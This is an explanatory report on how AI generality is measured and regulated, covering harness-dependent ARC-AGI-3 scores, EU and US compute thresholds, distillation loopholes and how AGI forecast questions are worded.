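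The choice of rule also affects how much a given improvement raises the score. If the developers of system A raise its speed from 30 to 40, the arithmetic mean rises by one point, the geometric mean by about two, and the minimum stays at 4. If they raise memory storage from 4 to 14, the arithmetic mean again rises by one point, but the geometric mean rises by eight and the minimum by ten. A laboratory judged by the arithmetic mean will improve whatever is easiest to improve. For tracking progress over several years, the best choice is probably to report the full profile along with the arithmetic mean and the minimum, because the gap between those two numbers shows how uneven the system is.

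### The same model on two harnesses

Every score so far is for a "system", a term that testers can use to mean different things. In a test, a model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness adds two features that OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it uses compaction to condense long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

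| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

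Astra's best score is 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The choice of harness affects the score more than reasoning effort does. Astra scores 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort, and the Provider Adapter run costs less.

Mixing the columns produces false comparisons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that reports of Astra's launch, including TNW's own, compared its 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter harness and the 7.8% from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness Astra scored 62.7%, so the improvement was eightfold, not thirteenfold. Monitors already had reason to be careful, because OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026)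 had shown in July how much retained reasoning and compaction improved Sol's results. The finding that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels also comes from the Provider Adapter. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT‑6 Astra*, quotes an ARC Prize official on this result and on "human parity", but the quotation doesn't name the harness.

ARC Prize publishes both of Astra's scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker built for it. It is arguably the fairer comparison with people, since human players could remember their earlier thinking between moves. ARC Prize also tried a third harness that let Astra write and run code, which Astra used to build its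 own maze solvers and planners. Human players had no such tools, so that result isn't comparable with theirs.

Researchers disagree about whether a system's grade should reflect its built-in tools. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, tools included, because developers often don't disclose the parts, the parts may be impossible to separate, and users never interact with the model alone. They acknowledge that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator, and that a test of historical memory becomes a test of searching if the system can look things up. Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter, regarding long context windows and attached search tools as "capability contortions", which use a strength to cover a weakness and create an illusion of generality.

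The whole system is the right unit for forecasting AI's economic effects, since that is what firms buy, but the bare model on a fixed harness is better for explaining why scores rose. In either case, the record should include the model, harness, reasoning effort, tools, test set and date. Changing the harness partway through a series creates a break, so the old and new harnesses should both be run for an overlapping period. ARC Prize plans to keep reporting results from both harnesses.

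Even a score of 99.9% on the games covers only a small part of a system's profile. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

### Are people general enough to be the yardstick?

Apart from Legg and Hutter's formula, all these schemes measure machines against people. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long objected that human intelligence is itself specialised. People recognise faces at a glance but cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads. For example, a row of ten light switches has 1,024 settings, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules for which settings turn on a lamp, a number with more than 300 digits. People can learn only a tiny fraction of these rules, such as "on when more than five switches are up". Nearly all the others have no description much shorter than the full list of 1,024 answers,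 so nobody could work them out from a few examples.

Chollet accepts this objection but denies that it matters. He argues that any measure of intelligence applies to some range of tasks, and that for general AI the relevant range is the human one, so people are the proper benchmark. Legg and Hutter's work supports him indirectly, because they wanted a universal measure and still had to favour simple environments over complex ones. Every measure favours some tasks, and everyone can at least understand the reasons for choosing tasks that people face and care about.

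This answers the broad version of the objection well, but it doesn't address three narrower versions, each of which affects how people monitoring AI progress should interpret a grade.

"Human-level" often means a level that no human reaches. In the grid, Competent AGI requires performing as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The skilled adults are translators when the task is translation and accountants when it is accounting, so no single person comes close to meeting the standard. The ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues have a milder form of the same problem. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, one person in eleven would be. A system that beats the median in all ten is therefore well ahead of the median person, and one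 that falls below it in a single faculty may still have more even abilities than most people.

The top of the scale is unclear for a related reason. Morris and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as a general system that outperforms every human, while Genewein and colleagues describe it as more capable than large organisations of humans. A good hospital outperforms any one doctor, so a system could meet the first definition and still fall far short of the second. Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg worked on both papers, so readers can't infer the definition from the term alone, even when the same people use it.

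A human profile also has no place for abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues mention two that AI systems already have, perception by laser scanning and the direct generation of images. Human percentiles can't rank systems on such abilities, because any system that can do the task at all beats everyone. Some of these abilities may matter more to safety than another ten points in reading. A monitor can keep a separate list of them, scored in each task's own units, such as the error in a predicted protein structure, to track improvement even after systems outperform every human.

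## Deciding which models to monitor closely

Testing a model on ten abilities against a human sample takes too much time and money to repeat for every new release, so monitors need a quicker, cheaper way to choose which few models to test. Legislators have the same problem, and most of their solutions use training compute, which a developer can calculate before anyone tests the model.

### The EU's two thresholds

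The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which companies can build into many products. Under the Act, such a model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, though it doesn't have to match human ability at any of them. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release.

A developer can't check a model against the words "significant" and "wide". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reject a list of required abilities as unfeasible because models and their uses vary so much. Under the indicative criterion they offer instead, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn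 text into images or video. The type of output matters because language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other type brings such a wide range of abilities.

The figure of 10^23 comes from a recital in the Act, which treats models with at least a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and a large amount of training data as general. To convert this into compute, the Commission looked at eight unnamed models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters. Their training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the model with the most parameters had used the least. A working paper had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts. The Commission raised the figure tenfold because it decided that some of its earlier examples, which non-commercial groups had trained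 purely for research, were unrepresentative.

The criterion creates only an expectation that a model is general, since a model can meet it and still be too narrow, or be general without meeting it. The European Commission illustrates this with models that each took 10^24 FLOP to train, ten times the threshold.

| Model, trained with 10^24 FLOP | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
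| Language model trained on broad internet text | Yes | Probably |
| Speech transcription only | Yes, it generates text | No, the task is narrow |
| Music from written prompts and lyrics | Yes, it generates sung words | No, the task is narrow |
| Chess or video games only | No, wrong kind of output | No |
| Weather modelling only | No, wrong kind of output | No |

Another example is a model that only sharpens low-resolution images. The Commission says it meets the criterion because it generates images, although the criterion requires images made from *text*. The mistake doesn't affect the outcome, since the model is excluded anyway for performing only one narrow task, but two people who applied the criterion mechanically could disagree about whether the model meets it. The exception for narrow models also has the same problem as the Levels of AGI grid, because nobody has listed the tasks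 that make up a "wide range".

The Act sets a higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their providers must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. A model legally belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that they do. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, which may be before training ends. It can then present evidence that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, but safeguards are not grounds for an exemption. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model that used less compute as having systemic risk.

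### The threshold in California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The definition also requires generality, because a foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, repeat the definition almost word for word.

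New York's original act differed from California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

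| | EU (systemic risk) | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Must the model be general? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Start | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, main duties from 2028 |
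| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

Developers below the revenue threshold must still publish basic facts about their frontier models and report critical safety incidents, but only larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer of a general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP has the EU's heaviest duties for that model but none under the state laws.

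The EU and California also differ in how their thresholds can be changed. The European Commission can adjust its threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. An earlier version of the Californian bill let the state's attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but according to a California Assembly committee analysis, the drafters removed this power to answer opponents. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and stopped covering models below the compute threshold. The state's Department of Technology must now recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to act on them. Such thresholds go out of date quickly, as the old US export threshold for computers did, so one that only a new law can change is likely to be outdated for much of the time it is in force.

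### Is training compute a good stand-in?

Developers of large models reserve chips months ahead, so they know roughly how much compute a model will take before training starts. A capability test can't give such early warning. The amount also combines a model's size and its training data in one number. For many language models, it is approximately

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, counting repeats. One of the European Commission's eight examples has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (0.6 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12), or about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer can instead multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they actually reached.

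Both methods are easy for the developer but much harder for anyone else. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure, so if a developer reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold. An outsider has to guess each input. If the guesses for chips, time and utilisation could each be too low by a factor of 1.5, the estimate could be too low by a factor of 3.4. An error that large hardly matters for a model at 10^27 FLOP, but it can determine whether a model near a threshold is classified as above or below it.

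Two engineers with the same logs will agree on how many operations the chips performed, but they may disagree about which operations count. The Commission includes compute used to generate private training data, even if the developer later discards the data. It leaves out failed experiments, safety tests and the training of models that score another model's answers. The three state laws count the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes. They don't mention generated data. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for training and 2 × 10^25 to generate private data. The EU total is 1.1 × 10^26, but on a literal reading of the state laws the total is 9 × 10^25, which is below the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model.

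The California Legislature tells the reviewers of its definitions to prefer measures that are simple, that developers can determine early and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria. It is weakest as a predictor of what a model can do, which none of the criteria cover.

### How a compute threshold decays

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor $g$ each year, a capability that first took 10^25 FLOP takes, after $t$ years,

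$$C(t) = \frac{10^{25}}{g^{\,t}}.$$

If g = 3, training a model with the same capability three years later takes 10^25 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. If g = 6, it takes 10^25 / 216, or about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the EU's compute threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose.

| g | After 1 year | After 3 years | Years until it takes only 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 5.6 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 7.8 |
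| 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 2.6 |

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) gives the best-known estimate of g. It analyzed more than 200 test results for models published between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That makes g about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, so a value of 6 is just outside the interval.

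*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives a reason to expect slower decay in small models. Its small-scale experiments and survey of published results accounted for less than a hundredfold gain over the same period, which would make g about 1.5. Most of the remaining gain came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and its advantage grows with the amount of compute. Decay may therefore slow as a capability moves into smaller training runs. However, both studies measured how well models predict text, and their data end before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so neither figure should be taken as the rate at which the compute needed for, say, hacking ability falls. A monitor can use 1.5 to 6 as a working range for g and check whether a decision changes within it.

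The same threshold can also become too broad, depending on its purpose. Suppose the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, from 10^25 to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP in three years. A model trained with a sixty-fourth of the leader's compute would then still meet the EU's threshold, although the law is aimed at models that match the most advanced. The European Commission accepts that the level of ability this requires changes over time. A single threshold can't serve every purpose, because a monitor should raise it to follow the frontier but lower it to follow models with a particular dangerous capability. The Institute for Law & AI uses the term "governance misspecification" for a legal category that drifts away from its goal, and the term fits a threshold that has become either too broad or too narrow.

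### Computation after training, and distillation

A model can also do better by using more compute when it answers, which doesn't count as training compute. On ARC Prize's Standard harness, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored more than three times as high with maximum reasoning effort as with low effort.

Repeated attempts can also raise a model's success rate. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem 5% of the time. If a user makes 100 independent attempts and a program can recognise a correct answer, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Repeated attempts help much less when answers are hard to check. The user, not the developer, decides how many attempts to make, so nobody knows the final number when the developer notifies a regulator.

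Distillation undermines the threshold more directly. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "parent", and the student picks up much of the parent's ability at a fraction of the cost. The Commission leaves the parent's own training out of the student's total. For example, take a parent with 500 billion parameters that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Generating a token takes about a third of the computation of training on one, so two trillion tokens of private training data cost

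$$2 \times (5 \times 10^{11}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 2 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Training a student with 100 billion parameters on five trillion tokens, including these two trillion, takes another 3 × 10^24 operations. The student's total is 5 × 10^24, half the EU threshold. With the parent's training included, it would be 5.5 × 10^25.

The exclusion makes sense because, if every student model inherited its parent's compute, a tiny model that summarises e-mails would count as a systemic risk. A company that distils its own model may not benefit from the exclusion, because the European Commission treats whatever a provider does after the main training run as development of the same model, and names distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary. It is unclear how the two fit together. In New York, an earlier State Senate bill defined distillation as training a smaller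 model, with similar abilities, on a larger one or its output, but the amended act has no such clause.

### Specialised models that generality leaves out

The thresholds so far can miss general models that are too small, and a category based on generality can also exclude models that are large enough but work in only one field. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research institute in California, released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA instead of human language. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. If each nucleotide is one token, the formula gives 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12), or about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 22 times the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model.

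Evo 2 still probably falls outside the EU category. The Commission chose language because models use it to communicate and reason, and a DNA model does neither, even though a string of DNA letters is literally text. Even if DNA did count, the exception for narrow models would probably apply. The Commission's power to designate smaller models covers only general-purpose ones, so it wouldn't change this result. In the United States, Evo 2 is far below the threshold of 10^26 operations and would also have trouble passing the generality test.

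It is unclear how much this matters for safety. In 2025, researchers used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked in the laboratory. This could lead to new treatments for infections, but similar methods might help someone design a more dangerous pathogen. The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, and turning a design into a working weapon would take much more work. Even so, the three state laws list help with biological weapons first among the catastrophic risks they cover, yet they apply only to general models. A monitor concerned with that risk should test specialised models before deciding they are harmless.

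### Capability tests, domain thresholds and developer size

Capability tests measure what the monitor wants to know, and they remain useful when training becomes more efficient. A distilled model that can write working cyberattacks fails a safety test regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The European Commission mentions benchmarks as a possible future way to identify general-purpose models. But tests can't be run until a model exists, their results depend on the harness, and a model may do worse in a test than it would for a determined user. They also miss dangers nobody has written a test for. Running a full set of tests on every model would incur the expense that the monitor was trying to avoid by selecting models.

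A domain-specific compute threshold is a simple way to cover specialised models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations for most models and at 10^23 for those trained primarily on biological sequence data. Evo 2 would have been well above the lower threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Domain-specific thresholds miss fields that their drafters didn't think of. They can also miss mixed models, since a model trained on 40% biological data isn't trained "primarily" on it. Like other compute thresholds, they also become less useful over time.

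Developer size is easy to check in company accounts, and a size threshold spares small firms. For monitoring, spending is a better measure of size than revenue, because a start-up that has raised $3 billion and sold nothing has no revenue but can still spend heavily. According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a Michigan bill uses spending rather than compute, and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. At an assumed $2 an hour for a chip that performs 989 trillion operations a second at half its top speed, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP and $100 million buys about 8.9 × 10^25. If the rental price halves, the same money buys twice as much compute, so developers can train larger models without reaching the threshold. No test of developer size catches a small team that distils or modifies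 someone else's model. The California Legislature acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk.

The models below are invented, and show what each rule would select if a monitor used it alone.

| Model | Compute above 10^25 | Strong on general tests | Biological model above 10^23 | Revenue above $500 million |
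|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading chatbot from a large company | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Distilled model from a start-up | No | Yes | No | No |
| DNA model from a non-profit laboratory | No | No | Yes | No |
| Expensive but mediocre chatbot, no revenue | Yes | No | No | No |
| Speech transcriber from a large company | No | No | No | Yes |

Only the revenue rule selects the transcriber, which is a good reason to use revenue as the states do, to decide how heavy the duties are rather than which models to monitor. Someone who monitors AI can look at any model that meets at least one of the other three conditions. A false alarm then leads to a short set of tests rather than a legal duty, so it makes sense to set the compute threshold low and run the full tests only on models that do well on the short ones.

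Any combination of rules will miss some models, and the monitor can estimate how many by testing a random sample of those left out, as with papers and patents. Suppose the rules leave out 1,000 models in a year, and the monitor gives the short tests to 50 of them at random. If two should have been on the list, that implies about 40 among the 1,000, though with so small a sample the true number could be anywhere from about 5 to 140. If both are distilled models, the monitor should sample distilled models next. Rerunning the tests on a few small models each year and comparing their scores with those of models that once needed 10^25 FLOP is also worthwhile, because it gives a direct estimate of g for the abilities the monitor cares about.

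## Writing an AGI question that can be forecast

Forecasters have no AGI to test yet, so their forecasts depend heavily on how the question describes the event, and two descriptions that sound almost alike can produce dates decades apart. People who monitor existing models, by contrast, can test them and correct a bad choice of definition later.

### Every task or every occupation

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues when machines would outperform people at everything (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). They worded the question in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more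 cheaply than human workers. Both wordings exclude work where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and concern feasibility, not adoption.

The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116. The team calculated these dates by fitting a smooth curve to each researcher's three pairs of years and probabilities, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reached 50%. The dates are therefore not the middle respondent's answers, although writers often call them medians.

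The researchers put FAOL 69 years after HLMI, and FAOL has had the later date in every round of the survey. This order is as strange as the gap. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI.

| Survey | HLMI, 50% chance by | FAOL, 50% chance by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
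| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

(The paper on the 2016 round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), put FAOL 122 years away, which would be 2138. The small difference probably comes from later changes to the analysis.)

The last row comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the newest report from the project behind the series. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the survey's figures. The report came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, so the latest value in the series, 2042, reflects opinions that are nearly two years old. About 10% of those invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

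Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. The two sets of questions differed in more than their definitions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, so someone who feared a war might have allowed for it only when answering about FAOL. The FAOL question also came last, after respondents had estimated when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would be automated and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last.

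Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) offered two more possibilities in the preprint of the same paper. People may include physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks, or they may have answered about adoption despite the instruction.

The second of these is easy to believe, because even specialists have misread the survey's wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the US research organisation RAND, describes the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey's wording ruled that out. At one point it also attaches the survey's HLMI dates to AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is an older and much easier definition. Respondents working through a long questionnaire could misread the wording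 too.

Physical work seems a weaker explanation, because manual trades were not in the top five categories when respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last. The most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and health professionals with 56.

Asking respondents to name a last occupation may explain much of the gap. FAOL depends on the last occupation to be automated, and respondents had just imagined one. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a blog post on the results, thezvi suggests that people may expect humans to keep at least one job. The combined forecasts fit this idea, because their 10% dates are only ten years apart (2027 and 2037), while their 50% dates are 69 years apart. However, fear of disruption could produce the same pattern.

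A simple experiment could separate these explanations. The next survey could ask some respondents the FAOL question without the sequence of occupations, and ask others the question with the full sequence and the assumption about undisrupted science. Whichever change removes more of the gap identifies the more important cause.

Even with the same definition of HLMI, the forecast date can depend on whether respondents give a year or a probability. In 2023, half the respondents gave the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, and their combined answers put a 50% chance 17 years away. The other half gave the probability for a given year, and their combined answers put a 50% chance 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers with equal weight, and nobody knows which format is more accurate.

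AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the HLMI results, which give the earlier of the two headline dates, have received far more coverage than the FAOL results. It merges both into one estimate to prevent selective quotation. Publishing the two dates side by side is better because a merged date, though harder to misuse, would hide that the respondents' answers are inconsistent.

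### Other questions and their dates

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a regular panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on earlier questions. In April and May 2026 it asked the panel for the probability that more than half of its members will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has two long-running questions about general AI, one with a lower bar than the other. The Metaculus dates below come from its list of questions on 26 July 2026.

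| Question | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes four tests: a written conversation, language puzzles, school mathematics and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes four harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| HLMI, 2024 survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 |
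| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Most panelists agree that a system on sale beats the 90th-percentile professional at non-physical work | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| FAOL, 2024 survey | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2098 |

The dates span 70 years, and any of them could appear in a headline as the date for "AGI". The spread is not all due to wording, because the groups giving the dates also differ. The panel's definition leaves out physical work, which should make it easier to meet than HLMI, but its experts give a later date.

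The table leaves out several parts of the full definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must beat the 90th-percentile professional, judged by performance in 2025, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It can cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. For work that costs $50 an hour, the limit is $250, whereas HLMI would have to cost less than $50.

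The 2050 is also a conditional date. The median expert gives an 80% chance that the event happens before 2100, and 2050 is the median year *if* it does. The unconditional chance by 2050 is therefore only

$$0.80 \times 0.50 = 40\%.$$

For the overall chance to be 50%, the conditional chance must be 0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5%. The experts' conditional chance is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it reaches 62.5% in about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people, but comparing 2050 directly with an unconditional date gives an error of about seven years.

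Forecasting what a panel will say is also different from forecasting what will happen. In an earlier round, the Institute asked experts what share of the panel would choose a scenario of rapid progress as the best match for 2030. The average answer was 23%. According to a comment on *introducing leap the longitudinal expert ai panel*, the Institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario and corrected it after criticism. For example, if everyone is sure that 23% of the panel will choose the scenario, the chance that a majority will choose it is close to zero.

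Surveys can also use the same label for different definitions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, also uses the abbreviation HLMI, but defines it as machines that are collectively able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This definition leaves out the hardest tenth of the tasks and sets no condition on cost. Joining its dates to the series in the first table would create a series break even though the label stays the same.

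### Capability, deployment and social change

Sarma and colleagues sort forecasts by which of three stages they predict. *Capability* is reached when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* comes when widely used products or routines include it. *Societal transformation* begins when AI measurably changes productivity, jobs, security or relations between states on a large scale. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

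| Target | Stage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Capability, in one field | It could replace the whole coding staff of an AI project |
| HLMI and FAOL | Capability | The wording asks for feasibility only |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Capability, made public | Nobody has to use the system |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Between capability and deployment | The system must be on sale at a limited price |
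| Transformative AI | Societal transformation | Society must change as much as in the agricultural or industrial revolution |

"Automated coder" is a term from the AI Futures Project, a group that models how fast AI could speed up its own development. It's a useful early target mainly for people who think automated AI research will quickly bring the other abilities. "Transformative AI" leaves open which abilities cause the change. Forecasters often translate it into a tenfold increase in the economic growth rate. If the world economy normally grows by 3% a year, it would instead grow by 30% and double in under three years rather than about 23.

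The time between stages can be long. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the old delays will hold for AI. A forecaster who expects a capability in 2032 and thinks its economic effects could lag by 5 to 30 years would forecast those effects for between 2037 and 2062. Most of that uncertainty comes from the lag rather than from AI research.

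Asking about the stages separately shows where people disagree. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared US adults with staff at Anthropic, the AI company that published the survey. About 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff, but only 5% of US workers, think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. But the link between people's expectations for their own job and for unemployment was very similar in both groups. A single question about "the impact of AI by 2030" would have shown a large disagreement without showing that much of it was about capability.

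### One Metaculus question taken apart

In the stronger Metaculus question, forecasters predict when someone will devise, test and publicly announce "the first general AI system". Unlike HLMI, the question has *resolution criteria*, written conditions for deciding whether and when the event has happened. A single system must meet all four criteria.

- It reliably passes a two-hour Turing test in which judges can exchange text, images and audio with it and try hard to expose it. Someone has to organise such a test, and AI companies usually train their chatbots to admit that they are machines. A capable system could therefore exist for years before anyone tried.

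- Given suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent. This is the physical task. It demands fine control of small parts, and no amount of skill at writing or mathematics can replace it. One demonstration is enough, so a successful system might still be unable to fold a shirt.

- It answers at least 75% of the questions correctly in every subject of a large multiple-choice test, and 90% on average. The answers are public, so a model may have seen them in training. A subject with a bad answer key can also block a good system. If 30% of the official answers in one subject were wrong, a system with perfect knowledge would score about 70% and fail.

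- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. This has the same weaknesses as the multiple-choice test, since faulty checks can reject correct programs.

The system must also be unified, so a developer can't pass by combining a chatbot with a robot that can only build this car. For example, the system should be able to report on its progress while it works. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a language model that sends commands to a separately trained robot controller is one system or two, and robotics firms build many of their machines roughly this way.

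A credible statement by the developers that their system meets the conditions can also resolve the question. This avoids the expense of a formal test, but it means a company's press statements could help determine the resolution date.

Sarma and colleagues think that platforms such as Metaculus produce earlier dates partly because a checkable target is narrower, and so easier, than AGI as people usually imagine it. That is probably true of the two written tests, which suit language models well. It is less clear for the model car, because a system that could do every office job but no physical work would fail that test. This question could therefore resolve later than one about non-physical AGI.

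### The arithmetic of joint conditions

A list of conditions that each look likely can be unlikely as a whole. If each of four conditions has an 80% chance of holding by some date, and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is

$$0.8^4 \approx 41\%.$$

For the combined probability to reach 50%, each condition would need a probability of about 84%. Forecasters who judge the list by their overall impression will tend to give an estimate closer to 80% than to 41%.

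The conditions are not really independent, because faster progress in AI makes all of them more likely. Suppose there is an even chance of a fast world, where each condition has a 95% chance, or a slow one, where each has 65%. Each condition still has an 80% chance overall, but the combined chance rises:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.95^4 + 0.65^4\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.815 + 0.179) \approx 50\%.$$

If the conditions were perfectly correlated, so that they all held or all failed together, the chance of meeting all of them would be 80%. That chance can never exceed the chance of the least likely condition.

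The event happens only when the last condition is met. Suppose the conversation and the two written tests each have a 95% chance of being passed by 2031, and the model car has a 40% chance. If the conditions are independent, the combined chance is 0.95³ × 0.40, or 34%. Making the other three certain would raise it only to 40%, while raising the car's chance from 40% to 60% would raise it to 51%. A forecaster should therefore spend most of their research time on robot hands.

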